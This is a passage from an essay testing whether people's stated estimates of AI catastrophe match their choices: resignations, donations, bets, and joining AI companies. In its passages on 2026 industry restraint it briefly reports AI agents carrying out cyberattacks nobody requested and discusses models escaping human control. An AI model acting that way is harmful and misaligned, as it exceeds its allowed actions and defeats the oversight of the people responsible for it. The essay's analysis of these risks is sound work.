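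Such a bet can also pay off for reasons unrelated to the belief behind it. Someone who bet against long-term inflation-linked bonds at the end of 2022 would have been well ahead by August 2026, at least partly because of inflation, tariffs and a war. Puts on AI companies could also have made money when their shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters reported worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction.

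Long-term interest rates also fell, whereas a panic about extinction should have raised them. According to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), the yield on ordinary 30-year government bonds dropped from 5.664% on 5 October to 5.295% on 23 November. Investors who had begun to doubt that anyone would be alive in 2056 should have demanded a higher return to lend until then.

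## Giving up jobs, pay and money to prevent catastrophe

People who leave a well-paid job to work on AI safety, or who give away part of their income, usually end up poorer, whereas a bet against government bonds may make a profit. A few of these people have risked far more money than anyone has staked on a public bet about extinction.

### When a sacrifice is good evidence

A costly signal is an act that someone would not find worthwhile without the belief behind it. A resignation meets this test for belief in AI danger if a person who thought AI harmless would not have made the same sacrifice. An employee who already disliked the job, or who thought the company's shares were worthless, may have sacrificed very little, whatever the shares were worth on paper.

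Giving up a large sum of money can be strong evidence that someone means what they say about AI, even though keeping it is almost no evidence that they don't. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker is sincere. The observer also assumes that 20% of sincere speakers would give up the money because of their belief, and that 2% of insincere ones would give it up for some other reason. If the speaker gives it up, the chance that they are sincere rises to 91%. If they keep it, the chance falls only to 45%, because most sincere speakers would have kept it too.

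A high estimate of the risk also makes some sacrifices smaller for the person making them. Shares that an employee can't sell until 2030 are worth about half as much to someone who sees a 50% chance that everyone will be dead by then as to someone who sees no danger. This difference is part of what makes giving up the shares a credible signal of belief, but it also means that outsiders tend to overestimate how much the believer thinks they are giving up.

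### Why prevention can be a better use of money than pleasure

In the savings model, even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% gains little by spending sooner, although Caplan expects sincere pessimists to borrow heavily and enjoy their final years. Anyone who cares about other people can do far more good by making the catastrophe even slightly less likely.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a person whose whole career cut that probability by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives in expectation.

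This calculation depends on how much a person can reduce the risk, not on how large the risk is. Someone who puts p(doom) at 2% and thinks a research programme could cut it to 1% has as much reason to join as someone who thinks the programme would cut it from 50% to 49%. Someone at 99% who thinks nothing will help has no such reason. So a move into safety work suggests that a person takes the danger seriously and hopes to reduce it, but it doesn't reveal whether their p(doom) is nearer 2% or 50%.

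Gowers agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, although he had always worried more about climate change. He joined because the stakes were high and he didn't know how worried he should be.

Soares argued for prevention by adapting a passage from C. S. Lewis. In 1948, Lewis wrote that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should find people doing sensible human things such as playing tennis, rather than huddled together in fear. Soares's version, which Gioino quotes, is "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties."

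### Four resignations

Soares left Google in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and has stayed there since. A Google engineer's pay and shares over that period would probably have come to much more than a nonprofit salary, and he could have gone back at any time. He is now the institute's president and the co-author of a well-known book, but he could hardly have counted on either in 2014, when few people took AI risk seriously. A more plausible alternative explanation is that he preferred the research, since someone who found the problem fascinating might have made the same move even with a low estimate. His estimate of more than 50% within ten years also dates from 2026, twelve years after he moved.

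Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI full time. Alexander quotes him as giving "between 10% and 50%" for the chance that his invention would destroy humanity, a wider range than the 10–20% he has also given. Hinton was 75, an age when many people stop working anyway, and had sold a company to Google ten years earlier, so he gave up much less than a young researcher with a mortgage would have. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of his sincerity. The years he then spent telling the public that his life's work might kill them are better evidence, because his age and wealth don't explain them.

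Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in 2024 because he was worried about how the company handled safety. According to Alexander, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity (his shares in the company). He seems to have kept at least some of it, because he later told Rob Price that he had a good deal of money, especially from equity. His willingness to risk the money is still better evidence of his sincerity than how much he ended up losing.

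Few people who thought AI harmless would have risked $2 million for the right to criticise an AI company. Kokotajlo may also have objected to gagging clauses on principle, but that doesn't explain why he had already stopped saving for retirement in 2020. His estimate of about an 80% chance of catastrophe would also have made the money less valuable to him. If he expected any catastrophe to come before he could spend it, the $2 million would have been worth about $400,000 to him in expectation. That is still a lot to risk, and he risked it before his forecasts made him famous.

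Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the best known of the four. He told Axios that he had been at the company for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any of their equity vested. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left with no equity. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars.

That figure probably includes shares that Coxon would have earned only by staying for years. Anyone who resigns gives those up, even for a better-paid job. His distinctive sacrifice was the equity he could have had by waiting another two months. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a researcher, Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months with about $700,000 in equity. If Anthropic's terms were similar, the equity from Coxon's first six months would have been worth roughly $500,000.

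A desire for fame doesn't easily explain why Coxon left before receiving his shares. His resignation post had over 150 million views within days, and he gave a series of interviews, but he could have published the same post in November and kept the shares. Leaving early makes more sense if he felt unable to carry on or wanted people to believe him. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which seems to have helped his credibility. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised him for giving no specific evidence of wrongdoing but counted the lost shares in his favour. He still owns equity in OpenAI, where he worked before Anthropic, so he has a financial interest in the industry and may have been able to afford the loss.

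Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he thinks the danger is serious, but his widely quoted statements don't include a probability to compare it with.

A day or two before he resigned, Coxon contacted Soares, who advised him to consider organising his coworkers instead of quitting. Soares later said he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored this advice. Soares has one of the highest estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, and even he didn't think that quitting was clearly the right choice, so critics can't assume that everyone who shares his fears would leave an AI company.

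### Other reasons to leave

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. He then set up the institute that Gowers advises. Gowers reports that Tsimerman was very worried that AI could kill everyone, but also that he saw little future in the kind of research he enjoyed.

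The second reason makes his sacrifice smaller than it looks. If AI systems will soon prove most theorems, a mathematician who changes fields gives up only a few years of rewarding work. The same is true of programmers and many others whose jobs AI might take over. Someone who expects rapid progress and no catastrophe could also have good reason to leave such a career, though not necessarily for safety work.

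Other departures are even weaker evidence of a person's p(doom). Ho left OpenAI because he thought AI companies were hugely overvalued. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and called for AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants. Someone who gave extinction a 1% chance could easily agree with him, since people expect nuclear plants to guard against much smaller risks. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, but he had already been working on safety at OpenAI, so he stayed in the same field.

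Most of the researchers who resigned over safety before Coxon had worked at their companies for years. Mills presumes their shares had already vested. If so, they gave up future pay but kept what they had earned, which in some cases may have been enough to live on.

The cost of a move also depends on a person's current pay. An OpenAI researcher who can earn Ho's $700,000 in eight months would probably give up a lot of money by joining a nonprofit, while a junior academic might get a pay rise from the same job.

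### The people who did not move

Alexander says dozens of other people left AI companies to warn about the dangers or became full-time activists. They are easy to find because they talk to journalists and publish their reasons. Measuring how often a high estimate leads to a career change would also require counting the people who gave the same estimate and carried on as before, and there seem to be far more of them.

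About 800 researchers gave high estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe in the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide were working on AI alignment in 2022. That number has certainly grown since, but the paper also cites a 2024 estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety.

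At least 38% of the researchers in the 2023 round had high estimates. Even if they wrote every safety paper in the field, safety would make up at most about 8% of their papers, assuming they publish as much as their colleagues. The calculation is rough because papers are hard to classify and researchers can help in ways other than publishing. But it suggests that most AI researchers with high estimates work on something other than safety.

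This doesn't mean they are insincere. A specialist in medical imaging may have no useful skills for safety research, or may doubt that one more researcher would make a difference. Tsimerman accepts that, at least in the short term, an international treaty to slow AI development would probably help far more than better mathematics. A researcher who agrees with him might sensibly sign open letters, vote accordingly and keep the same job. Some of the 72% who told Grace and colleagues that safety research deserved more priority may have wanted other people to do it.

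People with similar fears can also disagree about what to do. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI, told Price that her work there had contributed to her divorce, although the marriage had other problems. Her former husband, Ronny Fernandez, also thinks there is a good chance AI will kill almost everyone within decades, but he thinks treating AI companies as political enemies is likely to backfire. Someone who judged his beliefs by his willingness to protest would wrongly conclude that he saw little danger.

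A survey that asked experts about their saving could also ask about their careers. For example, if 2% of researchers with low estimates of the probability of catastrophe and 6% of those with high estimates had moved into safety work, a survey of about 370 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would need to give their estimates before they moved. Working with worried colleagues may make people more worried, so a high estimate could be a result of the new job as well as a reason for taking it.

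### What society should pay

Individuals give up tiny amounts compared with what economists think society should be willing to spend. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) starts with the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. Over twenty years, this would justify spending about 5% of national income a year if the money removed the risk, and less if it only reduced it. In his fuller model, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile in most of his cases, even if future generations are given no weight.

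For comparison, Jones's March 2025 draft estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. A rich country can therefore accept costs on this scale. But people could see Covid killing their neighbours and knew that staying at home would slow it down. Nobody can be as confident about what AI safety spending would achieve.

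Growiec and Prettner get much larger figures. They imagine a benevolent planner who acts for all of humanity and can give up part of everyone's consumption, every year for ever, to remove the danger from AI. To avoid a 10% chance of extinction at the moment when AI takes over, their planner would give up 87.5%. Under logarithmic utility, their equations for this case simplify to

share given up = 1 − exp(−p·(ln c + g/ρ)),

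where p is the chance of extinction, g is the yearly growth rate if humanity survives, and ρ is the yearly discount rate. The last quantity, c, is today's consumption divided by the level at which a person would be no better off alive than dead.

Growiec and Prettner set g at 30% and ρ at 3%. Their answer of 87.5% implies that c is about 47,000. A person who spends $47,000 a year would then find life worth living on anything over $1 a year, which is hard to accept. The table shows the formula's results for their values and for two more cautious sets of assumptions, all with ρ at 3%.

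| Chance of extinction | Growiec and Prettner's values | c = 50, growth of 30% | c = 50, growth of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 19% | 13% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 75% | 37% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% |

Even in the last column, the planner would give up more than a third of all consumption to remove a 10% risk. For a 1% risk, the share is close to Jones's 5%, although Jones's payments stop after twenty years.

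Growiec and Prettner also say that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption a year at Yann LeCun's very low estimate. This is misleading because their calculation assumes a 1% chance of extinction as soon as AI takes over and a further 1% chance fifty years later, or almost 2% in total if a takeover happens. LeCun puts the overall risk below 0.01%, partly because he doesn't expect a takeover. On Growiec and Prettner's own assumptions, an overall risk of 0.01% would justify giving up only about 0.2% of consumption a year.

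The planner's attitude to risk matters just as much. With logarithmic utility, which means a relative risk aversion of 1, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for growth of 30% a year. With a relative risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance. Two people with the same p(doom) but different risk aversion could therefore disagree about whether to build the technology.

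Actual spending is far below all of these figures. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. It surely spends much more now, but 1% of US output is about $300 billion.

### Why a selfish person would pay almost nothing

The planner's payment removes the danger for everybody, while one person's donation hardly changes it, so a p(doom) of 10% doesn't imply that someone should be giving away a large part of their income.

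Suppose that $1 billion of safety funding would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points (an assumed figure, since nobody knows the real one). A $10,000 donation would then cut the risk by one in 100 million, which is worth 10 cents to a donor who values their own life at $10 million. It is worth about $34 million to the US population as a whole, but a purely selfish donor wouldn't count that.

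Selfish people with high estimates could therefore refuse to donate anything and still vote for a tax of $5,000 a year to pay for AI safety. The tax would make everybody else contribute too, so each taxpayer would get a real reduction in risk. Critics therefore can't treat the refusal to donate as evidence of insincerity. They also shouldn't treat the vote as a costly signal, because it costs a wealthy professional nothing unless the tax passes.

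For an altruist, the same $10,000 would save about 83 lives in expectation, at $120 each. This estimate depends on how much $1 billion is assumed to reduce the risk. If it cut the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, each life would cost about $12,000. An altruist who thought malaria nets could save a life for $5,000 would then do better to buy nets, even if they put the chance of extinction at 50%.

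### What donations reveal

Henry, the researcher who is building a shelter, is the clearest example of an ordinary worker who donates heavily. According to the translation by 不懂经, he works at a small safety laboratory, gives a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits and has vowed not to date so that he can devote himself to the cause.

Giving up a third of one's income is a much bigger sacrifice than most changes to a pension. It is about ten times the 3% of spending that someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% would lose by ignoring the risk when they save. Henry spoke under a false name, so he gets no public credit for giving. Vanity is therefore an unlikely motive, but readers can't check how much he gives.

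Wealthier donors have promised far larger sums. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. A pledge costs the donor little until they pay it, and someone who keeps a fifth of a billion-dollar fortune is still very rich. Amodei also discussed the pledge as a response to the concentration of wealth, which AI could cause without physically harming anyone, so the pledge should not count as evidence of his p(doom).

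Even a completed donation can have several explanations. Tax relief reduces the cost, especially for employees whose shares have risen in value. Suppose an American donor pays income tax at 24% and capital gains tax at 15%, and owns shares that cost almost nothing and are now worth $100. Selling them would leave the donor with $85. Donating them instead may save $24 in income tax, so the $100 donation costs only $61.

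Social expectations also affect how people donate. Many people who worry about AI belong to the effective altruism movement, which encourages its members to give where their money will do the most good. A common pledge is 10% of income. Someone who would have given 10% to malaria charities anyway, and switches to AI safety because their friends recommend it, gives up nothing extra. Their choice of charity is some evidence of what they think is important, but the size of the donation isn't evidence that they think catastrophe is likely. Henry's giving is harder to explain this way because a third is far above the usual pledge, though his colleagues at the safety laboratory would presumably approve of it.

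Beliefs about the future can make people more generous even if they have no hope of preventing a catastrophe. Someone who expects to die in 2030 has less use for savings and might as well give them to a hospital now. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich also has a reason to give early, because their money will do much more good before the boom. Both might choose an AI safety charity, so a donation record alone wouldn't show which belief the donor held.

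A small donation this year is also weak evidence that the donor thinks catastrophe is unlikely. A donor may expect the most important opportunities to come when governments are about to decide on a treaty, or when researchers know which safety methods work, and so have reason to invest the money and give it away in 2029. Until then, they would appear to be saving like anyone else.

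## Building advanced AI while saying it may kill everyone

Some people with high estimates run or work for the companies building the AI they fear. To many outsiders, this looks like a much clearer mismatch than leaving pension contributions unchanged. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, he said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

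Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with Anthropic, discussed the risk with The Economist in July 2026. Fong's *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI* reports that he gave a 10–20% chance of AI annihilating humanity. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports only that he didn't deny it when the interviewer asked whether his figure was still 10–20%. She then asked whether he would board a rocket with those odds of exploding, and he said yes.

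People below the top say similar things. Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (post reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement on reducing the risk of extinction from AI (Fortune, 2026). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, expects that people will "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die (quoted in Axios).

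Musk's rocket is a poor comparison in one way, because a passenger risks only his own life. But he also said that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. If that is true, refusing to build it wouldn't make him or anyone else safer. The main defence of people like him starts from this argument.

### The case for taking part

Someone who accepts this defence reasons that other people will build advanced AI anyway, and that the danger depends on how carefully they build it. A careful person can lower the risk by taking part, either by building it more safely or by persuading others to. On this view, the greater the danger, the more good this does, so a high estimate of the probability of catastrophe is a reason to join an AI company.

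Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that building AI is unlike rolling "grim cosmic dice" because the builders' choices change the odds. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and it competes for staff by being careful. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

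The economics blogger Nicholas Decker makes a financial argument. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, reasons that monitoring and delays are expensive, so only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (An AI start-up, Mechanize, sponsored the post, though Decker says this didn't affect his views.)

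Amodei also wants the benefits of AI for their own sake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. These benefits are a serious reason to build AI, but they are only a weak reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. Even if AI would prevent all of those deaths, someone who cared only about people alive today should accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Amodei believes an extra year or two, used well, could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. Since his starting estimate is 25%, a great reduction must mean a good deal more than one or two percentage points.

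### The total risk and the difference one company makes

As with a move into safety work, the decision to join an AI company depends on how much a person would change the risk, not on their p(doom).

Suppose rivals will build superintelligence whatever a careful company does, and their version carries a 25% risk of catastrophe. If the careful company joins the race, it has a 40% chance of finishing first, and its version would carry only a 15% risk. But an extra competitor may also make everyone rush. The table compares the results, and all its figures are assumed.

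| What the careful company does | Risk if it gets there first | Risk if a rival does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | 25% | 25% |
| Joins, and nobody rushes | 15% | 25% | 21% |
| Joins, and rushing adds 10 points to every risk | 25% | 35% | 31% |

Joining is right in the second row, because it cuts the risk by four points, but wrong in the third. The founders could give a p(doom) of 25% and then decide either way.

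More generally, let q be the careful company's chance of getting there first, R the risk from a rival's system, r the risk from its own, and d the extra risk from rushing. Joining lowers the overall risk only if

d < q(R − r).

The figures in the table give a limit of 0.4 × 10, or four percentage points. Amodei acknowledges this kind of trade-off, writing that Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Nobody can check this directly, because that would require observing the same years without Anthropic.

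The calculation also differs between jobs at the same company. A safety researcher mainly lowers r, while an engineer who makes training faster may mainly raise d. Both effects shrink if the company would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good. So the argument supports Christiano's place on a safety committee much better than an ordinary job making models more capable.

If three companies each keep building superintelligence because they expect the other two to, the claim that rivals will build it anyway is true partly because all three believe it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes testing whether rivals would really carry on by having one company stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would lose some of its lead, but it wouldn't have to leave the race for good. Irving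 admits that the company would have to judge its rivals' reactions from ambiguous evidence, which companies aren't used to acting on.

### Self-interest and the race

In autumn 2026, people worried about AI argued over a strategy called SURA, "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters want AI companies to stop at once, whatever their rivals do, and want worried employees to resign and explain why in public. Scott Alexander opposes it. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. If both fail, he wants to keep open a "plan C", in which those companies get as far ahead as they can and use their lead to work on safety.

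Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to an ordinary race for dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys go faster so that the bad guys don't win. In the model, if two companies each see themselves as the careful one, each counts the benefit of beating the other and both add to the rush, even though at least one of them is using wrong estimates.

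Self-interest can also easily bias these estimates. In the example, joining is right if rushing adds three percentage points to the risk and wrong if it adds five, and nobody can measure the difference. The people making the estimate often have a lot of money at stake. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements offering around $400,000 for entry-level jobs, and a senior employee's shares may be worth far more. An engineer could honestly settle on three points rather than five without noticing that the salary had influenced the estimate. Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, thinks that at least some insiders believe in the danger and that many have found justifications for carrying on.

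This is a reason to put the burden of proof on them, though it doesn't prove them wrong, since well-paid people can also have good arguments. Mowshowitz (2026) puts the burden on them in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, where he says that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

A post read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) argued that people who joined AI companies for the sake of safety, and who would prefer a ban on the technology, should say so publicly. Doing so would help show that they aren't simply following the money. Someone who takes part only because they think the race is unstoppable can support a ban without contradicting themselves. Keeping quiet is harder to explain, although one obvious possible reason is fear of annoying an employer.

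The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects this kind of calculation. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. His argument is persuasive if one company's restraint would delay the catastrophe, but less so if a rival would reach the same point on the same day.

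### Are the warnings marketing?

A simpler explanation is that company leaders don't mean what they say. Alexander describes three versions of this accusation. Companies may be advertising their products, by implying that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone can also do office work. They may want to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. Or they may want regulation that leaves the market to a few large, well-connected firms. Axios reported that some people saw Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" because it came weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

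Prediction Market Prof (2026) suggests a fourth motive in *There's a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All*. The blogger argues that AI companies can't afford to keep spending so much on data centres, and that a safety scare would let them cut back together without admitting why. The post calls this a guess and gives no evidence from inside the companies.

Alexander replies that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried, including most of the academics in the survey by Grace and colleagues and people who gave up shares to leave. He also points out that leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and before he worked in technology, Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies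 neglect safety.

The 2013 debate is good evidence that Amodei's worry is sincere, because he had nothing to sell at the time. He might have lost the belief since and kept professing it, but it would be odd for him to stop worrying just as AI became much more powerful. High estimates from outsiders with no product to sell are less direct evidence, because an executive could repeat their warnings without believing them.

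Neither point shows that leaders state their probabilities accurately. A sincere person can still choose a number with an audience in mind, which could make it too high or too low. Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press to sound sensible. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence does not look like an attempt to advertise the company.

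Karpf, one of the harshest critics, believes that Amodei means what he writes but says his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposed rules all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its rivals adopt testing that it already does. Amodei would give better evidence that he puts safety first if he called for rules that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors.

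Marcus thinks years of talk about doom have made AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time. If he is right, even sincere warnings speed up the race, and anyone working out d should include them. His claim is hard to test because investors have many other reasons to fund AI.

Alexander's history also makes Amodei's conduct harder to explain, because Amodei feared in 2017 that competition would make AI companies careless, then went on to found one of the main competitors. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Amodei had first tried cooperation, by hiring an adviser who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI laboratories. The adviser recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how to raise more money and win. Amodei may have concluded that he could do more good at a company of his own. We can't judge from the 2013 debate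 whether he was right.

### What restraint cost the companies in 2026

If company leaders became more worried in 2026, their companies should have been willing to give up more, but much of what the companies did required them to give up little.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, mainly because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for. But most of his plan required other companies or governments to act too, and he wrote that coordination would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A coordinated slowdown may be the best policy, but calling for one is weak evidence of how much risk he sees, because it wouldn't put his company at a disadvantage.

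Sam Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei, Karpf reports. This was a big change for Musk, who had said in July that superintelligent AI was inevitable and there was no point trying to slow it down, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). Neither man would have to give anything up unless an agreement followed.

Anthropic did commit on its own to one part of the plan, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In October it began working with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The evaluators could publish something that damages the company. Karpf doubts they will restrain the company much, because the government doesn't require the arrangement and poorly paid evaluators may later apply for jobs at Anthropic.

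Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice in November, when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it.

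Some of that time also benefited the business. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, and a company unconcerned about extinction would still want to protect its models from theft. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's announcement, which is weak evidence that investors didn't mind the delay.

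Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve future models. He recommends 60 to 90 days as a starting point for the whole industry. Häggström calculates that even if six more generations of models remained before humans lost control, and all progress stopped during each wait, the policy would delay that loss by only 84 days.

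The real delay would probably be much shorter. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, going without AI help for 14 days would delay progress by about a week. The delay would be shorter still because Anthropic could keep using its older models. Over six generations, the policy would delay progress by at most six weeks.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the company has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its model releases. The requirements will cost OpenAI sales only if they delay a model. A model that misbehaves is also a bad product, so managers who put the probability of AI catastrophe at zero might have adopted similar requirements.

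Appointing Christiano required little sacrifice from OpenAI at first, but he might later hurt the company by voting against a profitable release, or by resigning and saying why. His appointment also made it harder for OpenAI to quietly ignore its safety committee, because he has given a 50% chance of doom. Christiano clearly acted on the participation argument by accepting, but he had already spent years on alignment, so his acceptance adds little to the evidence that he is sincere.

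Employees' fears are a different kind of evidence, since a company gives up nothing when its staff are frightened. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely and that some feared executives would choose profits over safety. These sources can't show how common such views are among thousands of staff. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

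Some employees want their companies to use future frontier models only internally. That would cost the companies a lot of revenue but might not make anyone much safer. A company could still use the models to build more powerful ones, and a model could escape human control before any customer had used it. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

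## What the choices of people with low estimates show

Bloom would have had no reason to question someone like Yann LeCun about his savings, because a person who puts the risk below 0.01% should pay into a pension like anyone else.

Ordinary saving and investing are consistent with a low estimate, but they barely test it, because someone who privately held a much higher one would lose little by doing the same. In the logarithmic savings model, a person who says 0.01% but privately believes 10% would lose only about 0.1% of their spending by saving for a whole career as if they saw no danger.

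As a rough example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a person with a low estimate is sincere. The observer assumes that 95% of sincere people with low estimates pay into a pension, compared with 85% of those who are secretly worried. Learning that the person pays into a pension raises the chance that they are sincere to only 53%. In the similar example about people with high estimates, giving up a large sum of money raised it to 91%.

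A low estimate may still be sincere and accurate. But critics who call sceptics more consistent than worried people are making an uneven comparison, because only the worried people's beliefs call for unusual choices.

### Choices that could test a low estimate

A sceptic could sell insurance against an AI disaster. For example, they might take $1,000 today and promise to pay $1 million if AI kills at least a million people by 2036, with the million held as security in a safe account that earns them interest. They would expect to pay out $100 and make $900 if they put the chance of disaster at 0.01%, but to lose $9,000 if they secretly put it at 1%. Selling on these terms would be good evidence that they put the chance at 0.1% or less. The evidence would be stronger if they would need the million more after a disaster than before, since a worried seller would then charge extra.

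This only works for disasters with survivors. Someone who thinks an AI-designed epidemic is fairly likely but extinction is almost impossible could sincerely say 0.01% for extinction and still refuse to sell.

A sceptic about extinction could make a prepaid bet, in effect a loan, at much less generous odds than the existing ones. At 2% real interest, a lender who saw no danger would want about $110,400 back after five years for each $100,000 lent. A lender who gave extinction a 10% chance in that time would want about $122,700. Agreeing to $111,000 would therefore suggest a credence below about 0.5%. Caplan's wagers did not test this, because he asked for double his money. In practice, the lender would worry mostly about the borrower, because a 2% chance that a stranger never repays matters twenty times as much as a 0.1% chance of extinction.

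No prominent sceptic seems to have offered either deal. That hardly counts against them, since most people never think of selling disaster insurance.

Rich sceptics could also turn down protection that they can easily afford. Max Levchin, who co-founded PayPal, opposes the fashion for survival planning among his peers because of what he thinks rich people owe to others. In Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*, the journalist Evan Osnos recounts that Levchin asks people with such plans how much they have given to their local homeless shelter. Levchin could object on these grounds whether or not he thought a collapse likely.

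### Yann LeCun's company

LeCun has committed his career to a forecast that most of the AI industry rejects. The Next Web (2026) reports that he left Meta in November 2025, after twelve years, because he believed that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were a dead end and that he could build something better more quickly elsewhere. In April, Brown University (2026) quoted him as calling the industry's expectation that these models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

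LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Samsung. The investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). If language models reach human level first, AMI may have little to sell. Founding it is therefore good evidence that he believes what he says about language models.

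LeCun's bet on AMI is much weaker evidence about his p(doom). Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* explains that AMI is trying to build "world models", which predict the results of actions so that a machine can plan, and that its goal is human-level reasoning and planning. LeCun is betting that human-level AI will come by a different route, and if he succeeds, he will have built the technology that worries other people. To keep his estimate below 0.01%, he must also believe that people can control such a system or that it won't be dangerous. The company won't test that belief until it builds one.

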